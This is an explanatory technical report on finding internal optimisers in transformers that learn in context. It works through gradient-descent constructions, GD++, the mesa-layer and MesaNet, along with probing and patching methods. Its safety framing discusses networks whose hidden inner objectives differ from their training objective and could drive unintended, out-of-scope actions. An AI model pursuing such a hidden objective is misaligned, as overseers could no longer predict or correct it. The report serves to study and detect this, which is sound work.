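# How to find and identify internal optimisers in transformers that learn in context

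## What an internal optimiser is and what would count as finding one

Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, to reduce a measure of error called the training objective. The weights stay fixed after training, but a trained transformer can still improve at a task while it processes a single input, which is called in-context learning. After a few worked examples, it often handles the next case correctly.

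One proposed explanation of in-context learning is that training has built a second learning procedure, called an internal optimiser, into the network. It would run each time the network processes an input and fit a small model of its own to the examples there. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) made this idea concrete in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*. They trained very small transformers on regression problems and found that the networks' predictions, and in the simplest case their weights, matched those of a textbook optimisation method. They described the trained networks as "mesa-optimizers", the usual term for internal optimisers. Whether the term fits depends partly on what the networks compute and partly on what "optimiser" ought to mean.

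### Inside a transformer

A transformer operates on a sequence of tokens. In a language model, tokens are fragments of text. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such models to non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct uses four tokens for the word "Colosseum". In experiments on synthetic data, a token is often a list of numbers. In both cases, the network converts each token into a vector and passes the vector through a stack of layers.

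The now common picture of those layers comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Every position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result to the stream, so whatever it writes stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. The stream may have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, so it can hold many pieces of information at once. The vectors computed for a particular input are called activations. If the weights never change, anything the network has learned from its context must be in the activations, so we have to look for it there.

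Each layer normally has two parts. Attention moves information from one position to another. It consists of several heads that work in parallel, and each head multiplies the vector $e_i$ at every position by three weight matrices, which yields a key $k_i$, a value $v_i$ and a query $q_i$. The head then updates position $j$ as follows:

$$e_j \leftarrow e_j + P\sum_i a_{ij}\,v_i, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q_j)}{\sum_m \exp(k_m \cdot q_j)}$$

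$P$ is a fourth weight matrix, which maps the result back into the stream. The number $a_{ij}$ sets how much of the value at position $i$ reaches position $j$, and it grows with the dot product of the key at $i$ and the query at $j$. In a language model, the sums run only over position $j$ and the positions before it. The fraction on the right, the softmax, makes these numbers positive and ensures they add up to one. Many experiments on internal optimisers omit the softmax and use $a_{ij} = k_i \cdot q_j$. This gives linear self-attention, whose output is a sum of products, as is a step of gradient descent on a linear model.

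The other part of a layer is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) describes as a two-layer feedforward network that processes each token position independently. An MLP can transform the information attention has brought to a position, but it cannot move information between positions.

NicholasKees and janus (2022) point out in *Searching for Search* that information in a transformer moves only upwards, from layer to layer, so the network's depth limits how many sequential steps a procedure can take for any one prediction. A layer also cannot call itself. Unless layers share weights, a subroutine that has to run three times needs three copies, and training has to find each copy separately.

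### Learning from the context

*No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space*, a sceptical essay on the 2022 result, gives an everyday example of in-context learning. A prompt asks for the capitals of France, England and Spain, with the right answer after each question, then asks for the capital of Germany, and a language model answers Berlin. The essay describes this as mostly identifying the problem and recalling the answer, because the model had stored the fact before the prompt began. The examples make it clear that an answer should follow the question about Germany, which on its own could just as well be the first in a list of questions about capitals.

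Suppose a prompt consists of the number pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by a lone 3, and the rule is to multiply by a hidden number that changes from one sequence to the next. The network can't rely on a stored fact, so it has to get the multiplier from the pairs. Von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks on a larger version of this task. In most of their experiments, a sequence held ten pairs, each with ten numbers as input and one as target. A linear rule connected inputs to targets and was drawn afresh for each sequence, so no two training sequences had exactly the same task.

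Both cases count as in-context learning. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024) defines the term to cover both learning a novel task and improving at an existing one, so long as the information comes from the prompt and the model's parameters do not change. A model can answer the capitals prompt without an internal optimiser, so in-context learning alone is not evidence of one. Answering the number pairs prompt requires something that behaves like estimation, and gradient descent is one way to estimate.

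Suppose the network does fit a small predictor to the pairs. Call this the implicit model, and suppose it is linear, so that its prediction for an input $x$ is $Wx$. Its squared error on $N$ pairs, and the change in $W$ from one step of gradient descent, are

$$L(W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - y_i\rVert^2, \qquad \Delta W = -\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,x_i^{\top}$$

where $\eta$, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The step moves $W$ in the direction in which the error falls fastest. With the two pairs above, $W$ is a single number $w$. Start at $w = 0$ with $\eta = 0.2$, and the error is 5. One step takes $w$ to 1 and the error to 1.25. The next steps take $w$ to 1.5 and 1.75, halving the distance to the true value of 2 each time, and the prediction for the input 3 climbs from 0 to 3, 4.5 and 5.25 on its way to 6.

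However, a transformer could use an implicit model without holding its parameters in any activation, so a researcher who looks for $w$ may not find it. Von Oswald and colleagues showed that a gradient step on $W$ is exactly equivalent to leaving $W$ fixed and changing the data. In the example, instead of moving $w$ from 0 to 1 in the first step, one can leave $w$ at 0 and subtract from each target the part that $w = 1$ would have explained. This turns the targets 2 and 4 into 1 and 2 and leaves the same remaining error. The second method suits transformers well because their layers already rewrite the vectors at each position.

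### Optimisers by structure and by behaviour

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) introduced the term "mesa-optimizer", from the Greek for "below". It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a space of possibilities, such as outputs, policies, plans or strategies, for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". A training algorithm qualifies because it searches among settings of the weights, and so does a planning program that compares possible plans. A mesa-optimiser arises when a training algorithm's search happens to find a network that is itself an optimiser.

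On this account, whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm it runs, not on what its behaviour achieves. Somebody optimised a bottle cap to keep water in a bottle, but the cap runs no optimisation algorithm. Hubinger and colleagues say the same of ordinary image classifiers, which training has optimised for low error but which generally optimise nothing themselves. A mesa-optimiser is the network itself, when the algorithm it implements is an optimisation algorithm, so the definition doesn't require a smaller agent inside the network.

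Internal optimisers were a safety concern because people choose a network's training objective but not its inner objective, the quantity that an internal optimiser reduces or increases while the network runs, and the two may differ. Optimisation might also arise where no one intended it and drive a system to extreme actions outside its proper scope. Hubinger and colleagues therefore wanted interpretability methods that could determine whether a system performs some kind of optimisation, what it optimises for, and what information it takes into account. With such methods, people could better foresee unintended behaviour and design training that selects against dangerous internal optimisers. No such methods existed in 2019. Hubinger and colleagues thought it would be hard to evaluate whether a given model was a mesa-optimiser, because researchers could see little of what networks compute and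 because "optimiser" had no general and precise definition. The lack of a definition was also an obstacle to formal verification, which requires a precisely specified property to check.

Interpretability research has since supplied some tools, which *PatchLens* divides into observational techniques, which read a network's internal state without altering it, and interventional ones, which modify an activation and measure the effect on the output. The linear probe is the most important observational tool for studying internal optimisers. A researcher records activations on many inputs and trains a linear map to recover a chosen quantity from them. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses a logistic regression that gives the probability that an activation carries a certain piece of information. If the probe works on new inputs, the activations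 contain the quantity in an easily readable form, but the network may not use it. NicholasKees and janus cite probes that recover "king safety" from the chess program AlphaZero. Such a probe might instead be tracking the number of pieces on the board, which correlates with king safety.

A causal intervention gives direct evidence about what a network uses. The researcher changes an activation or a component while the network runs and measures how the output changes. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes activation patching as a common method of this kind. The researcher runs the model on two different inputs, then reruns it on one of them with an activation replaced by its counterpart from the other run. Repeating this across many components shows which of them are responsible for the behaviour. It is difficult to change only one thing at a time. NicholasKees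 and janus ask, for example, what it would mean to make a chess network treat its king as safe without changing anything else it has computed about the position.

Using these instruments requires a definition of what to look for, and not everybody accepts that it should be internal search. *The ground of optimization*, by Alex Flint, defines an optimising system by its behaviour. Such a system tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, even if something disturbs it on the way. Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent on $(x^2 - 2)^2$. If someone interrupts the program and overwrites its current estimate with another number, it still reaches the square root of two once it resumes. Most software would crash or return a wrong answer. A team of builders with a blueprint also meets the definition,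 since they put back any walls someone removes overnight, and so does a ball rolling in a valley. A satellite does not, because it has no tendency to return to its old orbit after a nudge.

The definition appeals to experimenters because they can test for it by disturbing an intermediate estimate halfway up the network and seeing whether the later layers correct it. But the definition seems to cover too much when applied to the computation inside a network. NicholasKees and janus show this with an image classifier, which takes in a vast range of noisy images full of irrelevant detail and, layer by layer, narrows each one down to a probability distribution concentrated on a single label. That looks like convergence from a broad basin to a small target. Yet few people who worry about mesa-optimisers have image classifiers in mind, and Flint also lists a feed-forward network that identifies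 faces as an AI system that is not an optimising system.

Presumably the difference is what happens after a disturbance. If a classifier's activations are pushed far enough from "cat" towards "dog", it will output "dog", and nothing later corrects this. In gradient descent the data remain available, so the next step starts to correct the error. Requiring recovery therefore excludes the classifier, but it can also exclude procedures that find the minimum. If someone overwrites $w$ with 10 in the example above, the following steps bring it to 6, 4 and 3, but if only one step is left, the prediction is wrong. Transformers have few layers in which to recover, and the cleanest results on internal optimisers concern networks with exactly one layer. A procedure that solved for the best $w$ by algebra would find the minimum every time but could not show recovery, because it has no intermediate estimate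 to disturb.

### Whether gradient descent on examples qualifies

The 2022 paper started an argument over the 2019 definition, and a forum post about it, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, records the two opposing verdicts. The commenter davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". The argument for this view is that the possible values of $W$ form a search space, the squared error on the context pairs ranks them, and each step moves to a better one. This procedure came from training, not from anyone writing it into the network. The training loop, which everybody calls an optimiser, does the same kind of thing with the network's weights.

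Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought the label "vacuous". The objection concerns the requirement that an optimiser explicitly represent its objective. A program could accept any objective, work out its gradient and follow it, or it could compute a single fixed formula that happens to match the gradient of the squared error. The transformers in the paper do the second. In the two-pair example, the prediction for an input $x$ after one step is $0.1 \times (2 \times 1 + 4 \times 2) \times x$, which multiplies each target by its input, adds the products and scales the sum. The squared error does not appear in this calculation, and making the network minimise the absolute error instead would require a different formula. If a fixed formula is enough, nostalgebraist argued, then every program optimises something, because some function is always at its maximum when the program does whatever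 it does. Hubinger and colleagues had made almost the same remark about purely behavioural objectives, which even a brick can have. Nostalgebraist did accept that the networks implement gradient descent on squared error, if that phrase is read as the name of one indivisible procedure.

The objection is right about the formula, but it sets a very demanding standard. The square-root program in Flint's essay computes the objective on one line, but no other line uses the result. The update relies on a slope that Flint worked out by hand and typed in. On a strict reading of "explicitly represented", then, deleting the unused line would stop a textbook piece of gradient-descent code from being an optimiser, even though it would behave exactly as before. Flint treats retargetability, the ease of giving a system a new target, as something that varies among optimising systems. It is high for a robot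 whose goal sits in a few memory registers and absent for the ball in the valley. Treating it as a matter of degree seems the better approach here.

The charge of vacuity holds for an objective invented afterwards to match a program's behaviour, because such an objective predicts nothing. It doesn't hold for "squared error on the pairs in the context", which predicts how the network will behave on rules and data it was not trained on. Those predictions can turn out false.

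It is also unclear how fixed the formula has to be. Anwar and colleagues report a result by Bai and others that one transformer can implement several learning algorithms, such as one for regression and one for classification, and choose among them according to the prompt. The result does not establish whether ordinary training produces such a network. This matters for language models because a network that can only reduce squared error would not account for cases where the prompt determines what counts as a good answer.

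Other critics accept the term but doubt that the finding matters. People feared mesa-optimisers because such systems might predict how their outputs would affect the world and choose them accordingly. A network that fits a line to some numbers does not do this, and most functions are safe to minimise. These points are true of the regression experiments, but they don't rule out mesa-optimisation under the 2019 definition, which requires a search and an objective but does not require the objective to concern the outside world. By the critics' criterion, the ordinary training of most neural networks would not be optimisation either. The criticism does limit what the finding shows. Fitting a regression internally is good evidence that training can produce an optimisation procedure inside a network, which some people had doubted, but very weak evidence about internal planning. Hubinger and colleagues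 expected mesa-optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, and guessed that producing it sooner would take an artificial set-up designed to induce it. Training a small transformer only on regression problems is close to such a set-up.

In this report, "internal optimiser" means an optimisation procedure that training has produced inside a model and that runs when the model processes an input. The model need not represent the procedure's objective separately. Evidence that it does would be an additional, more worrying finding.

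### Five parts to look for

*Defining optimization* treats finding an exact definition as a core open research problem. It adds that even a formal definition might not let anyone determine in practice whether a given system is optimising, so effective methods are also needed. Anwar and colleagues describe two competing theories of in-context learning. The first is that it consists of pattern-matching heuristics that the model acquired in training and that remain closely tied to the training data, and the second is that it is mesa-optimisation. They write that controlled experiments show that transformers can perform mesa-optimisation, but not whether or when models trained on language do so, and that researchers disagree about which algorithm the networks run even for linear regression. They call for "more rigorous and generic methods" to distinguish mesa-optimisation from other forms of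 in-context learning.

Searching for an internal optimiser requires a hypothesis whose parts can be tested separately. The fullest one comes from *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023), which studied networks trained to predict the next element of a sequence. They proposed that such a network uses the tokens so far to build a model specific to that sequence, with parameters $\Phi$ that exist only in the network's activations. In their account, early layers pair each observation $s_{t'}$ with its successor $s_{t'+1}$, which serves as the target. Later layers use the gradient of the error on these pairs to improve $\Phi$, and the network then applies the fitted $\Phi$ to the current observation to predict the next one. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation space* describes similar steps for a language model,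 which would have to construct a model and a loss from the prompt, train the model on that loss layer by layer, run the trained model on the final question and turn the result into text.

Taken apart, these descriptions yield five things to find:

1. A data set that the network has built from its context, with inputs matched to targets.
2. An implicit model that the network can adjust, so that a different context gives a different predictor.
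3. An inner objective that ranks the possible settings of that model.
4. An update rule that moves the model towards better settings.
5. A read-out, by which the adjusted model produces the network's answer.

This checklist is original to this reference, and the literature has no agreed standard. It is stricter than the behavioural definition, which a classifier can meet without having an obvious data set or adjustable model. It is looser than the 2019 definition because the third item requires only a quantity that the updates can be shown to reduce or increase.

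Some of the items are easy to find. In the simplest regression experiments, the researchers supply the first one by placing each input and its target in the same token. An induction head, a circuit that finds an earlier occurrence of the current item and copies what followed it, also works with matched pairs and produces an answer, but it has no evident objective. Von Oswald and colleagues suggested in 2022 that even this could be seen as a special case of gradient descent, so the boundary is not sharp. The capitals prompt is weak on the second item because its examples select a task the model already knows, and choosing among finished predictors is a poor sort of adjustment.

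The parameters of an implicit model, the second item, may not appear in any activation, so the practical evidence for one is often that, with the context held fixed, the answers to all possible queries agree with a single predictor. In the linear case, one matrix $W$ accounts for every answer and changes when the pairs change. Good predictions are relevant to all five items but aren't enough to establish any of them, because two systems can make the same predictions using different algorithms.

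The third and fourth items are the hardest to separate, and the two-pair example shows how misleading a short run can be. Starting from $w = 0$, one step on the squared error takes $w$ to 1. One step at the same learning rate also takes $w$ to 1 on a different objective, the average of $y_i \, w x_i$, which only rewards predictions for being large where the targets are large. The two procedures then give identical answers to every query, even though the second objective has no best value of $w$, since it keeps rising as $w$ grows. After a second step, squared error has brought $w$ to 1.5 and the other objective has brought it to 2, which happens to be the right answer. A third step on the other objective overshoots to 3.

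## Writing down the algorithm to look for

Checking whether a network runs gradient descent requires first working out what gradient descent would look like in keys, queries and values. This calls for a candidate algorithm, an explicit learning procedure from which one can calculate the expected weights, activations and outputs. The simplest candidate, from the 2022 paper by von Oswald and colleagues, is a hand-built attention layer that performs exactly one gradient step. Most later candidates adapt this layer to deeper networks, to awkward data or to parts of a real transformer that it leaves out.

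### One gradient step in one layer

The construction starts from the squared error $L(W)$ of the implicit model $Wx$ on $N$ context pairs. One step of gradient descent changes $W$ by $\Delta W$, after which the error is

$$L(W+\Delta W) = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert (W+\Delta W)x_i - y_i\rVert^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert Wx_i - (y_i - \Delta W x_i)\rVert^2$$

The two sums are equal term by term. In the first, the model has changed, and in the second, each target has lost the amount $\Delta W x_i$. Attention layers rewrite data, so the second form is the one to build. The layer must add the following to the target at position $j$:

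$$-\Delta W x_j = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(Wx_i - y_i)\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

Each term is an error multiplied by a dot product of two inputs. Linear self-attention computes a sum of the same shape, a value multiplied by the dot product of a key and a query. So the key should be $x_i$, the query $x_j$ and the value the current error on pair $i$. If each token holds an input stacked on its target, $e_j = (x_j, y_j)$, these matrices do the job:

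$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\,I$$

$W_0$ is the implicit model's initial weight matrix. The value matrix contains $W_0$ and the projection contains the learning rate, so both are fixed once training ends. The query token enters as $(x_{\text{test}}, -W_0x_{\text{test}})$ and leaves with $-(W_0+\Delta W)x_{\text{test}}$, the negative of the new prediction, in its lower half.

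This example again uses the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), with a query of 3, $W_0 = 0$ and $\eta = 0.2$, so $\eta/N = 0.1$. Ordinary gradient descent predicts 3 after one step and 4.5 after two, and converges to the true answer of 6.

Now do the first step by attention. The keys are 1 and 2 and the query is 3, so the dot products are 3 and 6. The values are −2 and −4. The attention sum is $-2\times 3 - 4\times 6 = -30$, the projection scales it to −3, and reversing the sign gives 3, as before. The same layer also updates the two context tokens, which prepares them for a second, identical layer:

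| Token | At the start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | (1, 2) | (1, 1) | (1, 0.5) |
| Second pair | (2, 4) | (2, 2) | (2, 1) |
| Query | (3, 0) | (3, −3) | (3, −4.5) |

No token stores $W$. The targets shrink towards zero as the implicit model accounts for more of them, while the prediction builds up in the query's empty slot.

The query token must not supply a key or value. Including it would be harmless in the first layer, where its value is zero. In the second layer, its slot holds −3, and including it would change the prediction from 4.5 to 1.8. The matrices are also not unique, because only the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^{\top}W_Q$ affect the output, and doubling one product while halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Any comparison with a trained layer has to correct for this first.

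### More layers, and data that slow descent down

The layer returns tokens in the same format it receives, so stacking $K$ layers performs $K$ steps of gradient descent. The layers can share one learning rate or each have their own. This is the simplest multi-layer candidate, but as usual with gradient descent, it converges slowly when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

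Let $X$ be the matrix whose columns are the $N$ inputs. Along a direction in which $XX^{\top}$ has eigenvalue $\mu$, one gradient descent step multiplies the error by $1-\frac{\eta}{N}\mu$. Suppose two directions have eigenvalues 5 and 1. Setting $\eta/N$ to 0.2 removes all the error in the first direction but leaves 80% in the second. The best compromise is 1/3, which reduces the error to two thirds of its size in both. A deep network could take many such steps, but the networks in these experiments have only a few layers.

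Von Oswald and colleagues found that trained multi-layer networks did better than plain gradient descent, and they proposed a variant called GD++ to account for it. In GD++, each layer takes a gradient step and also transforms every input, including the query's:

$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma XX^{\top})\,x_j$$

The transformation turns an eigenvalue $\mu$ into $\mu(1-\gamma\mu)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues more than small ones. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the eigenvalues 5 and 1 become 1.25 and 0.81, and the next descent step, at the best step size, leaves only about a fifth of the error in either direction. This is a form of preconditioning, rescaling the data or the gradient so that descent is about equally fast in all directions. Transforming the inputs changes the rule that connects them to the targets, but the new rule is still linear and also applies to the transformed query, so the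 fit still carries over. GD++ doesn't have this benefit in the one-number example, because there is only one direction.

The extra work costs no extra attention head. The keys and queries stay as they were, and the other two matrices become

$$W_V = \begin{pmatrix} I & 0\\ W_0 & -I\end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \begin{pmatrix} -\gamma I & 0\\ 0 & \frac{\eta}{N} I\end{pmatrix}$$

so that each value now carries the input along with the error. GD++ adds one number, $\gamma$, to each layer, and that number can't be too large. An eigenvalue close to $1/\gamma$ almost vanishes, and the layer then loses the information in that direction. For contexts of 25 pairs, von Oswald and colleagues calculated that the spread of eigenvalues narrows as $\gamma$ approaches 0.1 and explodes soon after.

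GD++ computes its correction from the inputs in each context. If all contexts come from the same distribution, a network could instead store a single correction in its weights. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) analyses this option, using an update that multiplies the gradient by a fixed matrix $A$, the preconditioner, before subtracting it. In the attention layer, this only requires replacing the identity in the original construction's key–query product with $A$, which changes the similarity between two inputs from $x_i\cdot x_j$ to $x_i^{\top}Ax_j$.

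They also proved which $A$ is best for one layer. If the inputs are Gaussian, and the true rule is a random vector with no preferred direction, then the best $A$ multiplies the gradient along the $i$-th principal direction of the inputs by

$$\frac{1}{\frac{N+1}{N}\,\mu_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k \mu_k}$$

where $\mu_i$ now stands for the variance of the inputs in that direction. For very long contexts this is simply $1/\mu_i$, the inverse of the covariance matrix. In short contexts the second term holds the step back, much as a regulariser would. Suppose the variances are 4 and 0.25 and the context has 20 pairs. The exact inverse would multiply the gradient by 0.25 and 4, but the formula gives about 0.23 and 2.1. If all variances are 1 and the inputs have $d$ dimensions, $A$ reduces to an ordinary learning rate of $N/(N+d+1)$, or 10/21 for ten pairs of ten-dimensional inputs. A researcher can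 calculate that number before training anything, which makes it a good prediction to test.

### Sequences in which every token poses a new problem

A language model makes a prediction at every position from the tokens up to that point, rather than receiving a batch of pairs followed by one query. Von Oswald and colleagues (2023) adapted the construction to this setting, using sequences of observations $s_1, s_2, \dots$ in which each observation is a hidden linear function of the previous one, plus some noise. At time $t$, the observations so far supply the training pairs $(s_1, s_2), \dots, (s_{t-1}, s_t)$, the query is $s_t$, and the implicit model is a matrix $\Phi$ that should map $s_t$ to $s_{t+1}$.

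One layer needs little change. Each token holds the current observation, the previous one and a slot for the prediction, which starts at $\Phi_0 s_t$. Keys come from the previous observation and queries from the current one. The value is the error $\Phi_0$ makes in predicting the current observation from the previous one. Since each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, the layer takes one gradient step on a separate regression problem at every position in parallel.

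Stacking such layers does not reproduce gradient descent, however. In the original construction, every context token subtracts the same updated model's prediction from its target. Here each position uses a model updated only on the data it can attend to, so a later layer adds up errors from different models. In the number-pair example, if the first pair can attend only to itself, its target falls to 1.8 in the first layer instead of 1, while the second pair's target still falls to 2. The second layer then predicts 4.74 instead of 4.5. That happens to be closer to 6, but it isn't the second step of gradient descent. Von Oswald and colleagues expected the stacked procedure to be slower than gradient descent in general.

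Their solution leaves the targets alone and works on the query. It relies on the formula for regularised least squares, which adds a penalty of strength $1/\lambda$ on large entries in $\Phi$. The best prediction at time $t$ is

$$\hat\Phi_t s_t = \sum_{t'=1}^{t-1} s_{t'+1}\,(s_{t'}\cdot \tilde s_t), \qquad \tilde s_t = \left(SS^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}s_t$$

where the columns of $S$ are the observations before $s_t$. The sum on the left is ordinary linear attention with $\tilde s_t$ in place of $s_t$ as the query. So if earlier layers can compute $\tilde s_t$, one final gradient step from $\Phi_0 = 0$ gives the exact least-squares answer. Inverting a matrix is hard for an attention layer, but it can approach the result by repeated correction:

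$$\tilde s_t \leftarrow \tilde s_t + \alpha\left(s_t - \left(SS^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)\tilde s_t\right)$$

This is Richardson iteration, a standard method for solving linear equations. Attention is needed only to compute the product $SS^{\top}\tilde s_t$, which equals $\sum s_{t'}(s_{t'}\cdot\tilde s_t)$, so the raw observations serve as both keys and values. These observations stay unchanged in their own slots, so no position uses another's unfinished fit. The approximation improves with every layer. Von Oswald and colleagues also describe a faster version, Chebyshev iteration, in which each update includes part of the previous update.

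For the number pairs without a penalty, $SS^{\top}$ is 5 and the exact $\tilde s$ is 3/5. The attention sum is then $(2\times 1 + 4\times 2)\times 0.6 = 6$, the true answer. If the iteration starts from zero with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\tilde s$ goes from 0.3 to 0.45 and 0.525, and the predictions go from 3 to 4.5 and 5.25. Gradient descent on $W$ gives exactly the same predictions. (The published version of the iteration starts from $s_t$, so its early values differ.) Inside the network, gradient descent shrinks the targets, while the iteration changes the query, so the two can be distinguished here only by their intermediate activations.

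### Binding inputs to targets

Every construction so far needs each input and its target in the same token. Suppose instead that the example arrives as five separate tokens, 1, 2, 2, 4 and 3. A gradient step multiplies each input by its prediction error, which depends on the target, but no token contains both the input and the target. The network first needs a layer that brings them into the same token by copying, a step called token binding.

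Von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2022 that one attention head can do this if each token also carries a code for its position. Each code is 1 in its own position's coordinate and 0 elsewhere. The keys are these codes, and the query at each position is the code of the next position. The dot product of query and key is then 1 for the next token and 0 for every other token, so the head copies only the next token's content. It writes the target over the position code, which later layers no longer need. A softmax head can do the same if its scores are large enough to single out one position. In a model that attends only backwards, the later token has to copy from the earlier one.

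Binding takes one layer, so a two-layer network that receives inputs and targets separately can take only one gradient step. A rule that binds every pair of neighbours also produces false pairs. In the five-token example, it would bind the first pair's target (2) to the second pair's input (2), as if they were an input and its target.

Some tasks require binding more than two tokens. If each observation shows only part of a system's state, one previous observation isn't enough to predict the next. The 2023 paper by von Oswald and colleagues shows that, without noise, joining the last $k$ observations into one vector makes the task linear again, generally once the vector has at least as many numbers as the hidden state. If the hidden state has 15 numbers and each observation reveals five, the vector would need three observations. The candidate algorithm therefore implies how far back the early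 layers should copy, which a linear probe can check.

### Nonlinear tasks and softmax attention

A candidate that can only fit straight lines would explain very little of what language models do. But if an MLP first turns each input $x$ into a set of features $m(x)$, the attention layer can run the same gradient step on $\lVert Wm(x_i) - y_i\rVert^2$. The implicit model is still linear in $W$, but it can be a complicated function of $x$. In one experiment, von Oswald and colleagues used sine waves with random amplitude $a$ and phase $\rho$, which a straight line fits badly. Since $a\sin(x+\rho)$ equals $a\cos\rho\,\sin x + a\sin\rho\,\cos x$, an MLP that computed $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ would provide features that work in every context, and only the two coefficients would have to come from the examples.

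With features, the prediction after one step from $W_0 = 0$ is $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i, x_{\text{test}})$, where $k(x,x') = m(x)\cdot m(x')$. The function $k$, which measures how similar two inputs are by comparing their features, is called a kernel. The same formula describes kernel smoothing, a statistical method that adds up known targets in proportion to their similarity to the query and involves no descent. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that the smoothing view is limited to a single layer, because several layers can reduce the error step by step, which a single act of smoothing can't do.

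The softmax is harder to accommodate. One approach is to approximate softmax attention with linear attention. For a small score $z$, $e^z$ is roughly $1+z$, so softmax attention is roughly linear attention plus a constant, which a second head can subtract. Von Oswald and colleagues derived this correction after seeing two heads do much better than one on linear regression, though matching a gradient step was difficult even with two.

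Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, instead treat the exponential as useful. Their task is classification. The context contains labelled points on a sphere, and the implicit model gives each class a score, which a softmax at the output turns into a probability. The inner objective is cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities. Starting from $W = 0$, one gradient step gives the query the class scores $\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,k(x_i, x_{\text{test}})$, the same formula as before, except that $y_i$ is now a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. They then choose the Gaussian kernel, which for inputs of length one can be written as

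$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right) = e^{-1/\sigma^2}\exp\!\left(\frac{x\cdot x'}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The last factor is what softmax attention computes before normalising. One softmax layer can therefore perform a step of kernel gradient descent, which is gradient descent on a model that is linear in the kernel's features. The Gaussian kernel has infinitely many of these features. The width $\sigma$ depends on the scale of the keys and queries, so training can adjust it.

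Dragutinović and colleagues absorb the normalisation into a context-adaptive learning rate, which becomes smaller when many context points lie close to the query. They report that trained one-layer models mostly match this candidate. But it is strange for a learning rate to depend on the query, because gradient descent normally fits a model before using it on a query. The formula can also be described as an average of the context labels, weighted by similarity and multiplied by a constant. Both descriptions are mathematically correct, so a match with this candidate is weaker evidence of an optimiser than a match with several steps of GD++.

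### Layers with a built-in optimiser

If attention layers spend their depth approximating a least-squares solution, an engineer could save them the trouble and build a layer that computes it exactly. Von Oswald and colleagues did this in 2023 and called the result the mesa-layer. It has the usual keys, values and queries, but instead of a weighted sum it returns $\hat\Phi_t q_t$, where

$$\hat\Phi_t = \arg\min_{\Phi}\; \frac12\sum_{t'=1}^{t}\lVert v_{t'} - \Phi k_{t'}\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{2\lambda}\lVert\Phi\rVert^2 = \left(\sum_{t'=1}^{t} v_{t'}k_{t'}^{\top}\right)R_t, \qquad R_t = \left(\sum_{t'=1}^{t} k_{t'}k_{t'}^{\top} + \tfrac{1}{\lambda}I\right)^{-1}$$

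The layer uses recursive least squares, which updates $R$ from one position to the next instead of inverting a matrix from scratch for every token. With the number pairs and $1/\lambda = 1$, $R$ starts at 1, falls to 1/2 after the first pair and to 1/6 after the second. A single layer produces the prediction, $10 \times \frac16 \times 3 = 5$, which falls short of 6 only because of the penalty.

Von Oswald and colleagues also presented the layer as a test of their hypothesis. They reasoned that if ordinary transformers approximate least squares over many layers, then adding a layer that solves it in one step should improve them. It did on synthetic sequences, but this is not strong evidence for the hypothesis, because an exact least-squares solver should help on tasks that least squares can solve, whatever the original network was doing.

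The original mesa-layer was impractical for large models because it had to process tokens strictly in order, which made training slow. It also predicted text less well because it couldn't learn to forget old data. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) removed both limitations. At 400 million parameters, the original layer was about ten times slower to train than the new one, and its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 23% higher. The new layer keeps two running sums, one of values times keys and one of keys times keys, and a learned gate makes older data fade from both. For each query, it solves the least-squares equations by conjugate gradients, an iterative method that can run for many positions in parallel.

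The largest MesaNet, a language model with a billion parameters, matched a comparable transformer in average perplexity. It scored 10.1 to the transformer's 7.0 at unscrambling words from 100 examples, but did much worse at retrieving information from its context, scoring 41.8 to the transformer's 52.3. The number of solver steps can vary with the difficulty of the problem. When the solver stopped at a fixed accuracy instead of after the usual 30 steps, it took about nine steps on average and the model performed just as well.

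The same paper groups several existing layers into one family and classifies them by the objective each one descends. Linear attention corresponds to gradient steps on $-v\cdot\Phi k$. This objective has no minimum, but one step on it gave the same result as one step on squared error for the number pairs. Only the shrinking targets of a multi-layer construction distinguish the two objectives. DeltaNet takes one step on the squared error of each new pair as it arrives. With the number pairs and a step size of 0.1, linear attention predicts 3, DeltaNet predicts 2.76, and a mesa-layer without a penalty predicts 6.

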